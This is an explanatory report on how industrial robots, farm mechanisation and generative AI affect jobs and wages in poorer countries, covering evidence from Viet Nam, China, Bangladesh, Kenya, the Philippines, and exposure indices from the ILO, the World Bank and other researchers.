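The best evidence comes from Viet Nam, where the number of robots per thousand manufacturing workers grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) compared Vietnamese districts between 2014 and 2020. One more robot per thousand workers raised a district's total employment by about 6–9% and average wages by 2–4%. But it reduced formal wage jobs for people with only primary education by about 15%.

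Scaled up to the whole country for 2018 to 2022, the estimates imply that robots created 255,000 formal jobs for graduates and displaced 66,800 low-skilled formal workers. Both figures are very uncertain, with ranges of 39,000 to 471,000 and 15,000 to 119,000. Because the ranges overlap, a net gain is likely but not certain. The calculation also assumes that robots bought after 2020 had the same effect as earlier ones.

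Displaced workers seem to have either moved into informal work or left their districts. In districts with more robots, a larger share of low-skilled people in routine manual jobs worked informally, which the study defines as working without a pension. Low-skilled people also became more likely to leave these districts, while younger and better-educated people moved in. Men gained formal jobs, whereas women moved towards informal wage work and self-employment. The study compares districts and doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show how much a dismissed machine operator earned afterwards.

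Migration also makes these gains harder to interpret. The share of people with a job did not rise in exposed districts, because their population grew as fast as employment. If an engineer leaves one district for a job in another, the employment gap between the two widens even though the country has not gained a job. But wages also rose in neighbouring districts, so some of the benefits spread.

Another problem is that robots arrived in Viet Nam together with foreign factories. Companies were moving production out of China, partly because of its trade conflict with the United States, and the Vietnamese government was offering tax breaks and building industrial parks. Viet Nam had fewer than 25,000 robots in 2022. Even if firms had bought all of them since 2018, each would have created more than ten graduate jobs, which is a lot to attribute to one machine. Arias and colleagues controlled for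 trade with China, and their results changed little when they also accounted for foreign-owned firms and special economic zones. Still, an electronics company that opens a plant brings orders, managers and robots at once, so the estimated effect of the robots may include the effects of the orders and managers.

### China

Robots have done more visible damage in China. Giuntella, Lu and Wang, whose work the World Bank summarises, followed individual workers over time and found that exposure to robots greatly reduced employment and wages among salaried workers outside farming. They found that the least educated lost most, and that older workers, especially low-skilled ones, also did badly. Tang, Huang and Liu found that Chinese firms adopting robots hired more skilled workers, much as in Viet Nam.

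One explanation for the difference is that China has automated more. The Bank projected that China would reach the average of high-income countries, about 17 robots per thousand manufacturing workers, in 2026. Viet Nam had around 8 in 2022. In Viet Nam, the estimated job gains are smaller when the analysis includes the 1% of districts with the most robots, so displacement may grow as automation increases. Studies of Indonesia and Thailand, which also have far fewer robots per worker than China, found that gains outweighed losses or that displacement was limited.

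The methods also differ. If a factory dismisses 50 assemblers and hires 60 technicians from another province, a study of local employment would record a gain of ten jobs, while a study that follows individuals would record 50 job losses. The Chinese approach, which follows individuals, is better for studying who gets displaced, and no comparable study of individuals supports the more positive findings from Viet Nam.

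### Garments in Bangladesh

In 2019, according to The Fuller Project, the government of Bangladesh forecast that half a million garment workers, most of them women, would lose their jobs to automation. That was about one in eight of the industry's roughly 4 million jobs. Under Development, a newsletter on economic growth in poorer countries, reports that employment stayed flat between 2010 and 2024 while garment exports tripled.

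These figures suggest that each worker now accounts for about three times as much export revenue. Automatic cutters and knitting machines explain some of the increase. Higher prices, more expensive garments and better-run factories probably explain some too, since the figure measures the value of exports, not the number of shirts. If factories still needed as many workers per dollar of exports as in 2010, employment would have tripled. But higher costs would also have reduced their sales, so the gap between that level and actual employment doesn't measure how many jobs were lost to machines.

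The forecast seems to have been more accurate for women than for workers as a whole. Women once held more than 80% of garment jobs, but by 2023 they held less than 60%. With total employment flat, that means at least a quarter of women's jobs disappeared or went to men, or about 800,000 jobs in an industry of this size. The Fuller Project blames automation, which is plausible because a factory that buys an automatic cutter still needs an operator and a supervisor, and managers have usually given those jobs to men. Women long made up less than 5% of supervisors. But women's share may also have fallen because men joined as wages rose, or because production shifted towards factories that already employed more men.

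Abdullah Hil Rakib, a director of the country's main garment trade association, told The Fuller Project that the obstacle to women running machines was "a barrier in our mindset". He argued that automation should help women, because the operator of a heavy cutter only has to press a switch. In a training programme run by the World Bank's International Finance Corporation and the International Labour Organization, 60% of the trainees became supervisors. Women's share of the industry's supervisors rose to 12%, but this progress affects few of the women at the sewing machines.

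Viet Nam's experience also counts against the early fears of mass layoffs. Its textile industry employed 8.8% of the country's workers in 2020 and had hardly any robots. Arias and colleagues show that employment in the industry grew strongly over the preceding decade. The four industries with the most robots together employed less than 3% of workers. Forecasts based on what machines could do tend to miss this pattern. According to the World Bank, textile factories in poorer countries often could automate, but the machines cost too much compared with labour.

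### Tea in Kenya

Tea picking is an example of what happens to workers when machines are clearly cheaper. Rose Nyunja picked tea for 26 years in Kericho, Kenya's biggest tea-growing area. One evening in 2020, she returned to the staff quarters and found her door barricaded. The company had dismissed her, and its guards gave her an hour to remove her belongings. She told The Fuller Project that she now sells vegetables on the street and can barely pay her rent. Because the estate housed her, she lost her home along with her job, a kind of displacement people usually associate with mines and dams.

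Figures for the whole industry come mostly from people with a stake in the dispute. In 2023 the Kenya Plantation and Agricultural Workers Union estimated that the industry had lost 30,000 women's jobs in five years, and that women had made up 75% of tea workers in 2017 but only 60% of the 75,000 who remained. If these figures are right, women's jobs fell from about 75,000 to 45,000 while men's rose from 25,000 to 30,000. The union had secured a clause under which companies would keep workers on as machine operators, but labour leaders complained that the multinationals "flatly refused" to apply it.

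On the employers' side, Nicholas Kirui, a former head of the growers' association, gave a similar figure of 30,000 jobs lost in Kericho county alone, according to the Semafor article as reprinted by the agricultural consultancy UkrAgroConsult. Langat cites larger totals of more than 60,000, more than 80,000 and as many as 100,000, from different sources. Tudor had already used the figure of 80,000 in *Kenyan tea leaf lay offs*, an undated post on Amnesty's British website, when Unilever was still among the companies running the estates. These totals cover different periods and may count the same jobs twice, so they can't be added together.

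Company figures are smaller but more reliable. Langat reports that the workforce of Sasini, a listed Kenyan tea producer, fell by 46% in five years, from 4,656 employees to about 2,520. Machines may not account for the whole fall. Sasini attributed the loss of 267 jobs in 2023 to mechanisation, according to Food Business MEA's *Tea farmers in Kenya embrace mechanized plucking to reduce costs, boost earnings*.

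Browns, a Sri Lankan company with about 10,000 workers on its Kenyan estates, announced in late 2025 that about 2,000 employees would leave under a voluntary retirement scheme. But union leaders claimed that the company had already forced at least 3,000 into voluntary retirement (Tanui, 2025, *Tea Workers in Kericho, Bomet and Nandi reject Browns Tea Plantation outsourcing*). They also accused it of planning to outsource jobs to dismiss unionised staff. Some estates have cut shifts from eight hours to six, so workers who kept their jobs have also lost income.

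The companies argue that they have to mechanise to survive. Hand picking often makes up more than half of production costs, and competitors abroad already use machines. The companies also say that young people no longer want plantation work. Farms around Mount Kenya have relied on pickers from elsewhere in East Africa, which lends this claim some support. But a shortage of pickers there doesn't explain why estates in Kericho dismissed people who wanted to stay. Mechanisation is also spreading beyond the multinationals, since small farmers can now buy harvesters on credit.

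The union accepts machines in principle but wants limits on their use. Musambi reports in *Kenya tea company suspends operations after protesters burn machines* that after the burnings in May 2023, Ekaterra stopped work for two weeks, leaving more than 16,000 employees idle, and other large growers scaled down in solidarity. A local taskforce had already recommended that machines pick no more than 60% of the tea. Unions later won an agreement capping the machine-picked share at 65%, which Lipton and Browns told The Fuller Project they would honour. At the time only about 30% of the tea was picked by hand, so full compliance would have raised hand picking by about a sixth. The job cuts at Browns in 2025 suggest that the cap has not protected employment there.

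The productivity effect does little to help tea pickers, because an estate can't quickly grow more tea on the same land. Most of the saving goes to the owners or keeps a struggling estate in business, while local shops lose the pickers' spending. At least four schools in Bomet county closed over five years as families moved away, according to Langat.

### Farm machines across countries

Kenya's estates are not typical of farming as a whole. The World Bank compared about 100 countries between 1991 and 2021 and found that farm employment rose very slightly as tractors and other machinery spread. Doubling the amount of machinery went with at most about 1% more farm employment. The Bank concludes that people in East Asia left farming mainly because factories offered better wages, not because machines displaced them.

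That average can hide losses such as those in Kericho. A tractor on a small family farm may let the family plant more land, while a harvester on a large estate replaces hired pickers who own nothing. The effect on workers also depends on what other work is available. A Vietnamese farm worker could take a job in an electronics plant, but many former pickers in Kericho found only informal trade.

### Factory jobs that never arrive

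Historically, people who left farming could find work in factories. Britain, Sweden and Italy had incomes of around $35,000 a head, in today's money, when manufacturing's share of jobs began to fall, according to Under Development. India and much of sub-Saharan Africa reached that point at about $1,800. The economist Dani Rodrik called this pattern premature deindustrialisation in a 2016 paper. Using data for 42 countries, he found that manufacturing's share of employment now peaks at a lower level, and at a lower income, than it did for earlier industrialisers. Latin America did especially badly, while Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods largely avoided the problem.

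Rodrik attributes the change to both trade and labour-saving technology. As with the Mexican brackets, the machines can be abroad. When a country opens to trade, automation elsewhere can affect it through lower world prices before it has built much industry of its own.

Competition from China is a rival explanation, since Chinese factories could lower world prices in the same way through low wages and huge scale, with few robots. The timing favours this explanation, or at least counts against robots as the original cause, because Rodrik's data end in the early 2010s, when most poor countries had almost no robots. The geography also fits. Viet Nam borders China, joined its supply chains and later took over some of its orders. It added 4.3 million manufacturing jobs between 2010 and 2020 while its robot numbers rose sharply. According to the World Bank, manufacturing's share of jobs worldwide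 tends to rise when robots first spread and to fall later, but developing East Asia has so far avoided the fall.

Older forms of automation may still matter a great deal. Bangladesh kept its foreign customers and greatly increased its exports, yet garment employment didn't grow. Chinese competition can't fully explain this, since Bangladesh was winning orders. The bigger problem seems to be lost markets in Latin America and Africa, and fewer workers needed for each new order in successful Asian exporters. Robots could cut the number of workers per order further, but nobody has measured how many African factory jobs would exist without robots.

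Export jobs bring more than wages. Exports earn the foreign currency needed to buy equipment, and foreign customers can teach producers to improve. Under Development cites an experiment in which researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen rug workshops in Egypt. The workshops' profits rose by 16–26%, and they ended up making better rugs on the same looms. A country that never gets such orders also misses this learning, unless it can export services instead.

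### The invisibility hypothesis

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) extend the idea of missing opportunities to a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work. They worry that such systems would decide who gets credit, insurance, contracts and public help, and would favour people whose identity and transactions they can check. Informal workers and small producers would become "economically invisible". They would lose access to the systems that make their work pay, though machines would not take over the work itself, at least at first.

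A farmer who sells maize for cash has no invoices, so an AI system that handles loans can't estimate her risk and rejects her application. Without the loan she grows less and leaves even fewer records, which weakens her next application.

Lechuga López and Lara sketch three futures. In the best, AI gives everyone expert knowledge and location stops mattering. In the worst, rich regions no longer need the Global South's labour or markets, so its people go from being exploited to being irrelevant. They consider an intermediate future most likely, in which informal economies survive but gradually lose their links to finance and trade, while local elites stay connected. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, so its argument depends on its premises.

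The assumption that AI needs standardised records is doubtful. Older credit systems needed forms and payslips, but current AI models can read a photograph of a handwritten ledger or process a voice message. Lenders may still refuse such evidence because people can fake it. Even so, AI could make informal workers more visible, as phones already have to some extent. In research from Bangladesh, China, India and Viet Nam that the World Bank cites, 80% of farmers regularly used mobile phones to contact agents and traders. In Indonesia, informal workers in digital jobs earn almost as much as formal workers in non-digital ones, though this may partly reflect who gets digital jobs.

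Banks and insurers turned away people without papers long before they used AI, so it is also unclear how much AI would add to the problem. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that lenders reject informal borrowers more often after adopting AI than similar lenders without it.

The feedback loop is more convincing, and ordinary automation can start it. Low-skilled Vietnamese workers who lost formal jobs moved into work without a pension, and Nyunja went from a company payroll to selling vegetables on the street. Both moves took people out of the records that a lender or welfare office would check. Displacement and exclusion are therefore less separate than Lechuga López and Lara suggest.

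Complete irrelevance would require machines to undercut workers in almost every physical job, and the robot prices above show how far many low-wage factories are from that point. Lechuga López and Lara accept that physical work may last until reliable robots become cheap. People cut off from global markets could still trade with one another, although they would be poorer and short of foreign currency. Even in the worst case, Lechuga López and Lara expect land and natural resources to keep their value, with companies extracting the resources while employing few local people. A village could therefore lose its land to a mine even if nobody elsewhere needed its labour.

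## How much work in poorer countries generative AI could take over

Generative AI produces text, images, speech and computer code, and most of the work it can do is office work. A smaller share of workers in poorer countries have office jobs, so a smaller share of jobs there is at risk. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that share at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. Both figures are based on an exposure index, which rates occupations by how much of their work AI could do.

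### From tasks to a national figure

The International Labour Organization (ILO) and NASK, a Polish research institute, created the index and published it in 2025. *Disruption without Dividend?*, an ILO working paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), applied it to 135 countries.

The index starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Each task has a score for how feasible it would be to automate with generative AI, based on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. The index then records the average and spread (standard deviation) of the task scores for each occupation. If the average is high and the spread is small, AI could do nearly everything in the job. If the average is moderate and the spread is wide, AI could do some tasks but the worker would still have to do the others, so it is more likely to help her than replace her.

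Exposed occupations fall into four groups, called gradients, based partly on how much exposure varies between an occupation's tasks. Occupations in gradients 1 and 2 are more likely to be augmented, and those in 3 and 4 are more likely to be automated. There is some evidence for using this variation to group occupations. Hampole and colleagues, whom Gmyrek and colleagues cite, found in US data that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased when exposure varied more between tasks.

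The scores below are invented for an example accounts clerk, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show which tasks a clerk does in each of two offices.

| Task | Score | Computerised office | Paper-based office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices in the accounts | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Match payments to invoices | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Write payment reminders | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Answer suppliers' queries | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
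| Take documents round for signature | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| File paper receipts | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| **Average score** | | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Spread** | | 0.07 | 0.29 |

An index built on the computerised office would put clerks in one of the top gradients. A country's share of jobs at risk of automation is the percentage of its workers in all gradient 3 and 4 occupations, so clerks add three percentage points if they make up 3% of workers and half a point if they make up 0.5%. Clerks get the same score wherever they work, so the whole gap between 4.5% and 14.2% comes from differences in the mix of occupations.

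The estimates also depend on the cut-off for counting an occupation as exposed. Under the ILO index, about a quarter of occupations are exposed to some degree, and roughly 25% of the world's workers are in them. Cazzaniga and colleagues, at the International Monetary Fund, count every occupation above the median as exposed and arrive at about 40% of employment, a figure that Montes-Rojas and colleagues quote. The World Bank reports that the ILO index gives similar shares with the same cut-off.

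### What goes wrong with American scores

Most exposure indices take their tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations. The ILO replaced the American tasks with Polish ones, but this doesn't help much with Mali or Laos, where people with the same job title do different work. In the paper-based office above, the clerk's average score falls and the spread quadruples, which moves her job from the group that AI might replace towards the group it might help.

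Gmyrek and colleagues looked for this pattern in skills surveys from 46 countries. Within the same broad occupations, workers in poorer countries used computers less and did less analysis and problem-solving. When the researchers recalculated exposure from what people do at work, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. But they didn't recalculate the share of jobs at risk, so the 4.5% figure is still based on the assumption that a clerk in Accra works like one in Warsaw, and is probably too high.

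It is hard to tell how much too high these estimates are. In the surveys from poorer countries, 38% of people on average didn't answer the questions about reading at work, so Gmyrek and colleagues estimated the whole mix of tasks from answers about computer use. The surveys also covered only towns and date from 2012 to 2016. Many offices have bought computers since then, so the correction may be too large for today.

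The same task can be easier to automate in one country than another. Software can prepare customs documents if tariff codes and shipment records are digital. It can check who owns a plot of land if there is a reliable registry, but not if the answer depends on knowing whom to ask at the local office. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) therefore scores each task separately for each country. In low-income countries, 43.2% of scores are for tasks that would count as exposed to automation under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

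Researchers can't fix this by scaling down the American scores, because the ranking of occupations by exposure also differs between countries. The typical high-income country's ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the American one, compared with 0.76 in low-income countries.

### Why 4.5% and 61.6% are not comparable

Garg and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to score 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 countries, about 2.3 million combinations in all. For each combination, they gave the model a short description of the task and the name of the country. A task counts as exposed if typical employers in that country could use technology to do a substantial part of it, at acceptable quality and cost, and so use less labour. The instructions set the date at 2026 and excluded technology that only leading firms or pilot projects use. The exposed share ranges from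 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

| | 4.5% and 14.2% | 3.3% to 61.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Jobs | Tasks on a US list |
| Technology | Generative AI | All automation, including ordinary software and machinery |
| What counts | Occupations in which AI could do most of the work | Tasks in which technology could save a substantial amount of labour |
| What differs between countries | The mix of occupations | The score of each task |

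Garg and colleagues give each task equal weight however many people do it, so a country of farmers and a country of accountants would get the same figure if the language model gave each task the same rating in both. The ILO index would give two countries with the same mix of occupations the same figure, even if one had digital records and reliable electricity and the other had neither. The 61.6% for China doesn't mean that machines could do 61.6% of the work people do there.

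The World Bank and ILO figures, however, cannot confirm each other, because the Bank adapted its estimate from the ILO calculations by Gmyrek and colleagues.

In low-income countries, more than half of the tasks that Garg and colleagues count as exposed would go to software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, rather than to AI. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. If 10% of a poor country's tasks are exposed, AI would be central to only three or four of every hundred tasks there.

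According to Garg and colleagues, automation in poorer countries also leans towards replacing workers, but this applies only to exposed tasks. Suppose 10% of tasks in a poor country are exposed, and technology would mainly replace workers in 45% of those. That makes 4.5% of all tasks. In a rich country where 50% of tasks are exposed and technology would mainly replace workers in 30% of those, the figure is 15%. The poor country therefore has much less work at risk, even though a larger share of its exposed tasks would be lost to technology. In both rich and poor countries, technology could either replace workers or assist them in about half of the exposed tasks, depending on how employers organise the work.

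There is good evidence that the language model's scores contain real information about countries. This needed checking because a model given only a country's name may simply assume that poor countries automate less. Garg and colleagues tested the scores against real technology use. Their country-specific scores predicted firms' level of technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a prediction error 12.6% lower overall. They also improved predictions of AI use by firms in 19 of 23 countries in European data.

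Individual scores are much less reliable. A second language model agreed only 75% of the time on whether a task was exposed. For single tasks, people's use of Anthropic's Claude models is also barely related to the country scores (a standardised association of about 0.02), though the link is stronger for broader activities. None of these tests measures job losses.

### Online enough to lose, offline too often to gain

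About 8% of workers worldwide are in jobs that lean towards automation by generative AI, and 17% are in jobs that lean towards augmentation. Poorer countries have few of the jobs at risk and nearly as many of the jobs AI could help as richer countries do. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that unequal internet access undermines this advantage, because the workers at risk are already online and many of those who could benefit are not.

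AI could help shop assistants with stock and customers. They make up 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of the Polish ones have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau. By contrast, among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% work in occupations at risk of automation, and 72% of these are online.

The argument is convincing for the poorest countries but weaker for the Global South as a whole. In the 49 countries with suitable data, which do not include China, people without internet access held 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could help, or about 15%. Most people who could gain are therefore already connected. The true share without access may be higher, because data on low-income countries are scarce, or it may be lower, because some of the surveys are several years old and access has been spreading.

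Some small firms and firms with poor records have also tried AI. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. About a fifth of those with fewer than 20 workers had recently used an AI chatbot. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep mainly handwritten records used AI in some form.

Internet access alone does not lead people to use generative AI. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. This gap is 36-fold, while the gap in exposure is only about threefold. Cost, language and skills probably account for much of the rest.

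The claim that job losses will come quickly is still mostly a forecast. Low wages can delay the switch to AI, as they do with robots. Research cited by the World Bank found that advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace fell in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. The effect in the rest of the world was much smaller and statistically insignificant, although outsourced services have done worse.

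### Who holds the exposed jobs

The people most exposed to generative AI are mostly not the poorest. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. In the 16 Latin American and African countries where Gmyrek and colleagues could compare incomes, the exposed occupations that paid less than the median were all in gradient 1, where AI is least likely to replace workers. These occupations included driving, sales and craft work.

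Workers' exposure to generative AI depends more on their education than on their country's income. Among graduates, 32.5% are exposed in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones, a much narrower gap than for workers as a whole.

Women face more risk of automation than men because more of them do clerical work. In high-income countries, 17% of working women are in occupations at risk, compared with about 11% of men. In upper-middle-income countries, the shares are 10% and about 6%, and in low-income countries both are under 3%. Garg and colleagues also find that women are more likely than men to work in occupations where technology would replace people. They attribute the difference to women's occupations, since local conditions slightly reduce it.

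Younger workers are also more exposed. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 are in occupations at risk, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65.

AI's effect on clerical work matters for poor families even if few of their members work in offices now. In richer countries, clerical jobs gave many women and young people their first secure work. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does much of this work before poorer countries have created the jobs. This would be the office equivalent of premature deindustrialisation, and exposure indices would not measure it.

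### Informality, with and without income

Informal workers are less exposed to generative AI than formal ones. Montes-Rojas and colleagues found this in every Latin American study they reviewed. The ILO and the World Bank jointly estimate that AI could affect 26–38% of jobs in the region and that 2–5%, mostly formal ones, are at risk of full automation. A chatbot can take over little of a street fruit seller's work, but there are also fewer ways it can help.

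In a comparison across countries, Garg and colleagues found that those with more informal work had a smaller share of exposed tasks, but that technology was more likely to replace workers than to assist them in those tasks. The second pattern reverses among countries with similar incomes, so it is not necessarily bad news for informal economies.

In a made-up example, one poor country has 90% informal work and a 40% substitution share of exposed tasks, and another has 70% and 44%. Two richer countries have 50% and 28%, and 30% and 32%. Across all four countries, the substitution share tends to be higher where more work is informal, even though the more informal country in each pair has the lower share. The overall pattern appears because the poor countries have both more informal work and more of the automation that replaces people.

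Garg and colleagues suggest that registering workers may raise the cost of employing them faster than it raises their productivity, which would give firms a reason to replace them. Evidence from Brazil shows that stricter enforcement does raise labour costs, particularly for less productive firms. But the reversal is weak evidence that making work formal puts jobs at risk, because it is a correlation across 92 countries and the task scores may reflect assumptions about informal economies built into the language model that produced them.

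### When cheaper AI pushes people into informal work

Formal workers who lose their jobs to AI may move into informal work. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated when this would happen. In their model, formal firms produce tradable goods using machinery, formal workers and imported AI. Informal workers produce local services, such as haircuts and street food, using only their labour.

The key condition is how easily AI can stand in for formal workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use σ% more AI per worker. The condition is easiest to see in a simplified version with fixed wages. Let *a* be AI's share of what firms spend on AI and formal labour together, and let *e* be the percentage by which firms' use of the two together grows when their combined cost falls by 1%. For each 1% fall in the price of AI, formal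 employment changes by about

*a*(*e* − σ)%.

Formal jobs increase if *e* is larger than σ and decrease if it is smaller. Suppose AI is 5% of the combined cost, its price falls by 10% and *e* is 1. Formal employment then falls by 0.5% if σ is 2 and grows by 0.25% if σ is 0.5. As in the task model, the outcome depends on whether displacement outweighs the productivity effect, but here workers who lose formal jobs can move into informal work.

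Formal workers displaced by AI move into informal work, where each extra worker adds less output than the last. Their arrival also lowers prices for informal services such as haircuts, so informal pay falls. If AI instead complements formal workers, informal workers can gain too, because better-paid formal employees buy more of these services. The full model also includes investment and foreign debt, which can strengthen or weaken both outcomes.

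The model is limited as a guide to real economies because it assumes that only formal firms use AI. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, and some of them could use a chatbot on a phone. An experiment in Kenya suggests that the benefits would be uneven. An AI adviser on WhatsApp improved results for small businesses that were already doing well, while weaker ones followed its generic advice and did worse.

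The simulated 1% fall in the price of AI is also far smaller than the recent real one. According to the World Bank, the price of processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) with a model as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. The direction of the effect may still hold after a fall of more than 99%, but σ would probably change as AI became able to do more of each job.

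### How quickly the estimates age

Exposure scores go out of date as AI improves, and the ILO's are from 2025. They also rate tasks one at a time, so they may miss the effect of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own. In the World Bank's survey, about 10% of firms in the six developing countries already used agents or AI to automate whole processes, compared with 24% in the United States.

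Rankings of occupations by their exposure to generative AI seem to stay accurate for longer than estimates of the level of exposure. The ILO's 2023 and 2025 scores have a correlation of 0.91, so an occupation near the top in one year is usually near the top in the other. Clerks will probably remain among the most exposed workers for some time, but the claim that only 4.5% of jobs are at risk could become outdated much sooner.

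The World Bank has tried to project total exposure to AI, including jobs that AI would help, to 2035. About 21% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed now. In the moderate scenario, 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and the share of jobs exposed reaches 25%. In the advanced scenario, the rate is 10% a year because AI also becomes able to do manual work. The unexposed share of occupations then falls from 75% to about 26% in ten years (0.75 × 0.9¹⁰), and more than half of jobs in these countries are exposed. The Bank assumed both rates, so the range between the results mainly shows how much exposure depends on robots that can farm, sew and build.

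The Bank concludes that the spread of AI matters more for poorer countries than technical progress, because use could grow almost twentyfold by 2035 while exposure could grow only a few times. The comparison is lopsided because use starts near zero, while exposure starts at 21% and so can't even grow fivefold. Better AI also tends to attract more users, so the effects of spread and technical progress are hard to separate.

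Exposure can also rise without any progress in AI. If poorer countries move towards the job mix of rich ones over 40 years, exposure in the moderate scenario reaches just over 30% by 2035 instead of 25%. If a government put its land registry and customs records online, existing software could automate more of its clerks' work.

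## Call centres, software services and data work

A company that sends its customer calls to Manila owns no machines there and ships nothing, so it can leave by signing a contract with another supplier and rerouting the calls. If it stopped buying brackets from a Mexican factory, it would have to find another factory or build one at home. Whoever takes over the calls has to learn the company's products and connect to its computer systems, but can be a supplier in any country or a software company selling an AI agent.

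The work is also already done on computers, so AI can process the same emails and calls and use the same programs as the staff. Low wages slow the adoption of robots in poorer countries, but they protect these jobs less because an AI agent can cost less than even a badly paid worker.

The workers at risk are mainly in middle-income countries. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank study (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), reports that the IT and business services industry employs more than 5 million people in India, about 1.8 million in the Philippines and about 1.2 million in all of Africa. The 44 least developed countries together accounted for only 0.2% of world exports of digitally delivered services in 2023.

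### Replacing distant workers or making them more useful

*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2–10 for a human agent and pennies for an AI agent. In the task model, the break-even elasticity is 1/*c*, where *c* is the proportional saving from automation. If AI handles a $2 call for 10 cents, *c* is 95%, so employment grows if a 1% price cut raises demand by more than about 1.05%, compared with 3.3% for the factory in the earlier example. But people don't phone their bank more often when calls become cheaper for the bank to answer. The post describes "a lump of calls to answer", so total demand probably responds too weakly to save the jobs. A call centre can still grow by taking calls from other call centres.

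AI can help distant call centres win work. Suppose a call costs $6 to answer in Ohio and $4 in Cebu, a city in the central Philippines, but misunderstandings add $2.50 to each call answered in Cebu. The total there is $6.50, so the client keeps the call in Ohio. If software that softens accents cuts the cost of misunderstandings to $1, Cebu becomes cheaper, at $5, and the call moves there. It stays until AI can answer it alone for less than $5, or until the same software makes agents in a country with lower wages easy enough to understand. Bjurman Bergman and Wang warn of this second danger, because Filipino agents have long had the advantage of an accent that American customers find easy to follow.

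Some evidence suggests that language tools increase trade. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%, according to research described by Fortune (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that a modern version of this effect might now be occurring in call centres. But call centre agents, unlike eBay sellers, may end up competing with the software that assists them.

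AI also raises the output of agents who keep their jobs. In a study that Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite, a generative AI assistant helped agents at a large American customer service centre resolve 14% more chats an hour, with the biggest gains for the least experienced. At that rate, about 877 agents could handle the same number of chats as 1,000 did before. The study measured each agent's output, so it can't show whether the company later employed fewer agents.

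Philippine call centres often divide their staff into three levels. Level 1 agents reset passwords and update customer profiles, level 2 agents know a particular business such as hotels, and level 3 agents deal with fraud and other sensitive cases. Some firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that AI could take over up to half of the simple tasks within three years, and that they planned to cut level 1 jobs by up to 10% in 2025. Level 1 agents could move up if there were enough harder calls. But firms have little reason to train them, because staff turnover is high and competitors quickly recruit anyone with better skills.

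Automation has replaced workers more slowly than the difference in cost would suggest. Many clients have old computer systems and poor data, and some won't pay for automation before they know what it will save. According to the LessWrong post, a few companies dismissed their call centre workers and rehired them soon afterwards, and customers strongly prefer talking to people. Those reports are partly based on AI that was weaker than what companies can buy now.

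### The worldwide fall in call centre jobs

The broadest measure of employment comes from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which the workforce data company Revelio Labs published in October 2026. Global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and the latest fall was the steepest. There were no year-on-year falls in Revelio's 62 earlier quarterly readings, which go back to 2009.

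The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries, but employment also stalled or fell at call centres in middle-income countries. These should have grown faster if companies had been sending more calls abroad. Until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, their employment had moved in line with other office jobs in the same countries. Those jobs have continued to grow, so a general slump in office work can't explain the break.

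The comparison makes AI a likely cause, though it can't rule out other causes specific to call centres, such as customers using apps instead of the phone. Company statements also suggest that AI is a cause. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25–50%.

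Most people who leave call centres don't reach the better office jobs that are still growing. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data work, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures probably leave out people who left to sell food from home or found no work, so the true outcomes may be worse.

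### Slower growth in the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.90 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. Its contact centre and business process segment grew by roughly 60,000 workers, or 3.7%, to 1.68 million, as the economist JC Punongbayan reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

But the industry has lowered its expectations. In July 2026 its trade association, IBPAP (2026), projected between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers by 2028, below the target of 2.5 million in its 2022 plan.

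| Projection for 2028 | Workers | Change from 2025 | Growth needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 target | 2.50 million | +600,000 | 9.6% |
| Revised, best case | 2.14 million | +240,000 | 4.0% |
| Revised, worst case | 1.85 million | −50,000 | −0.9% |

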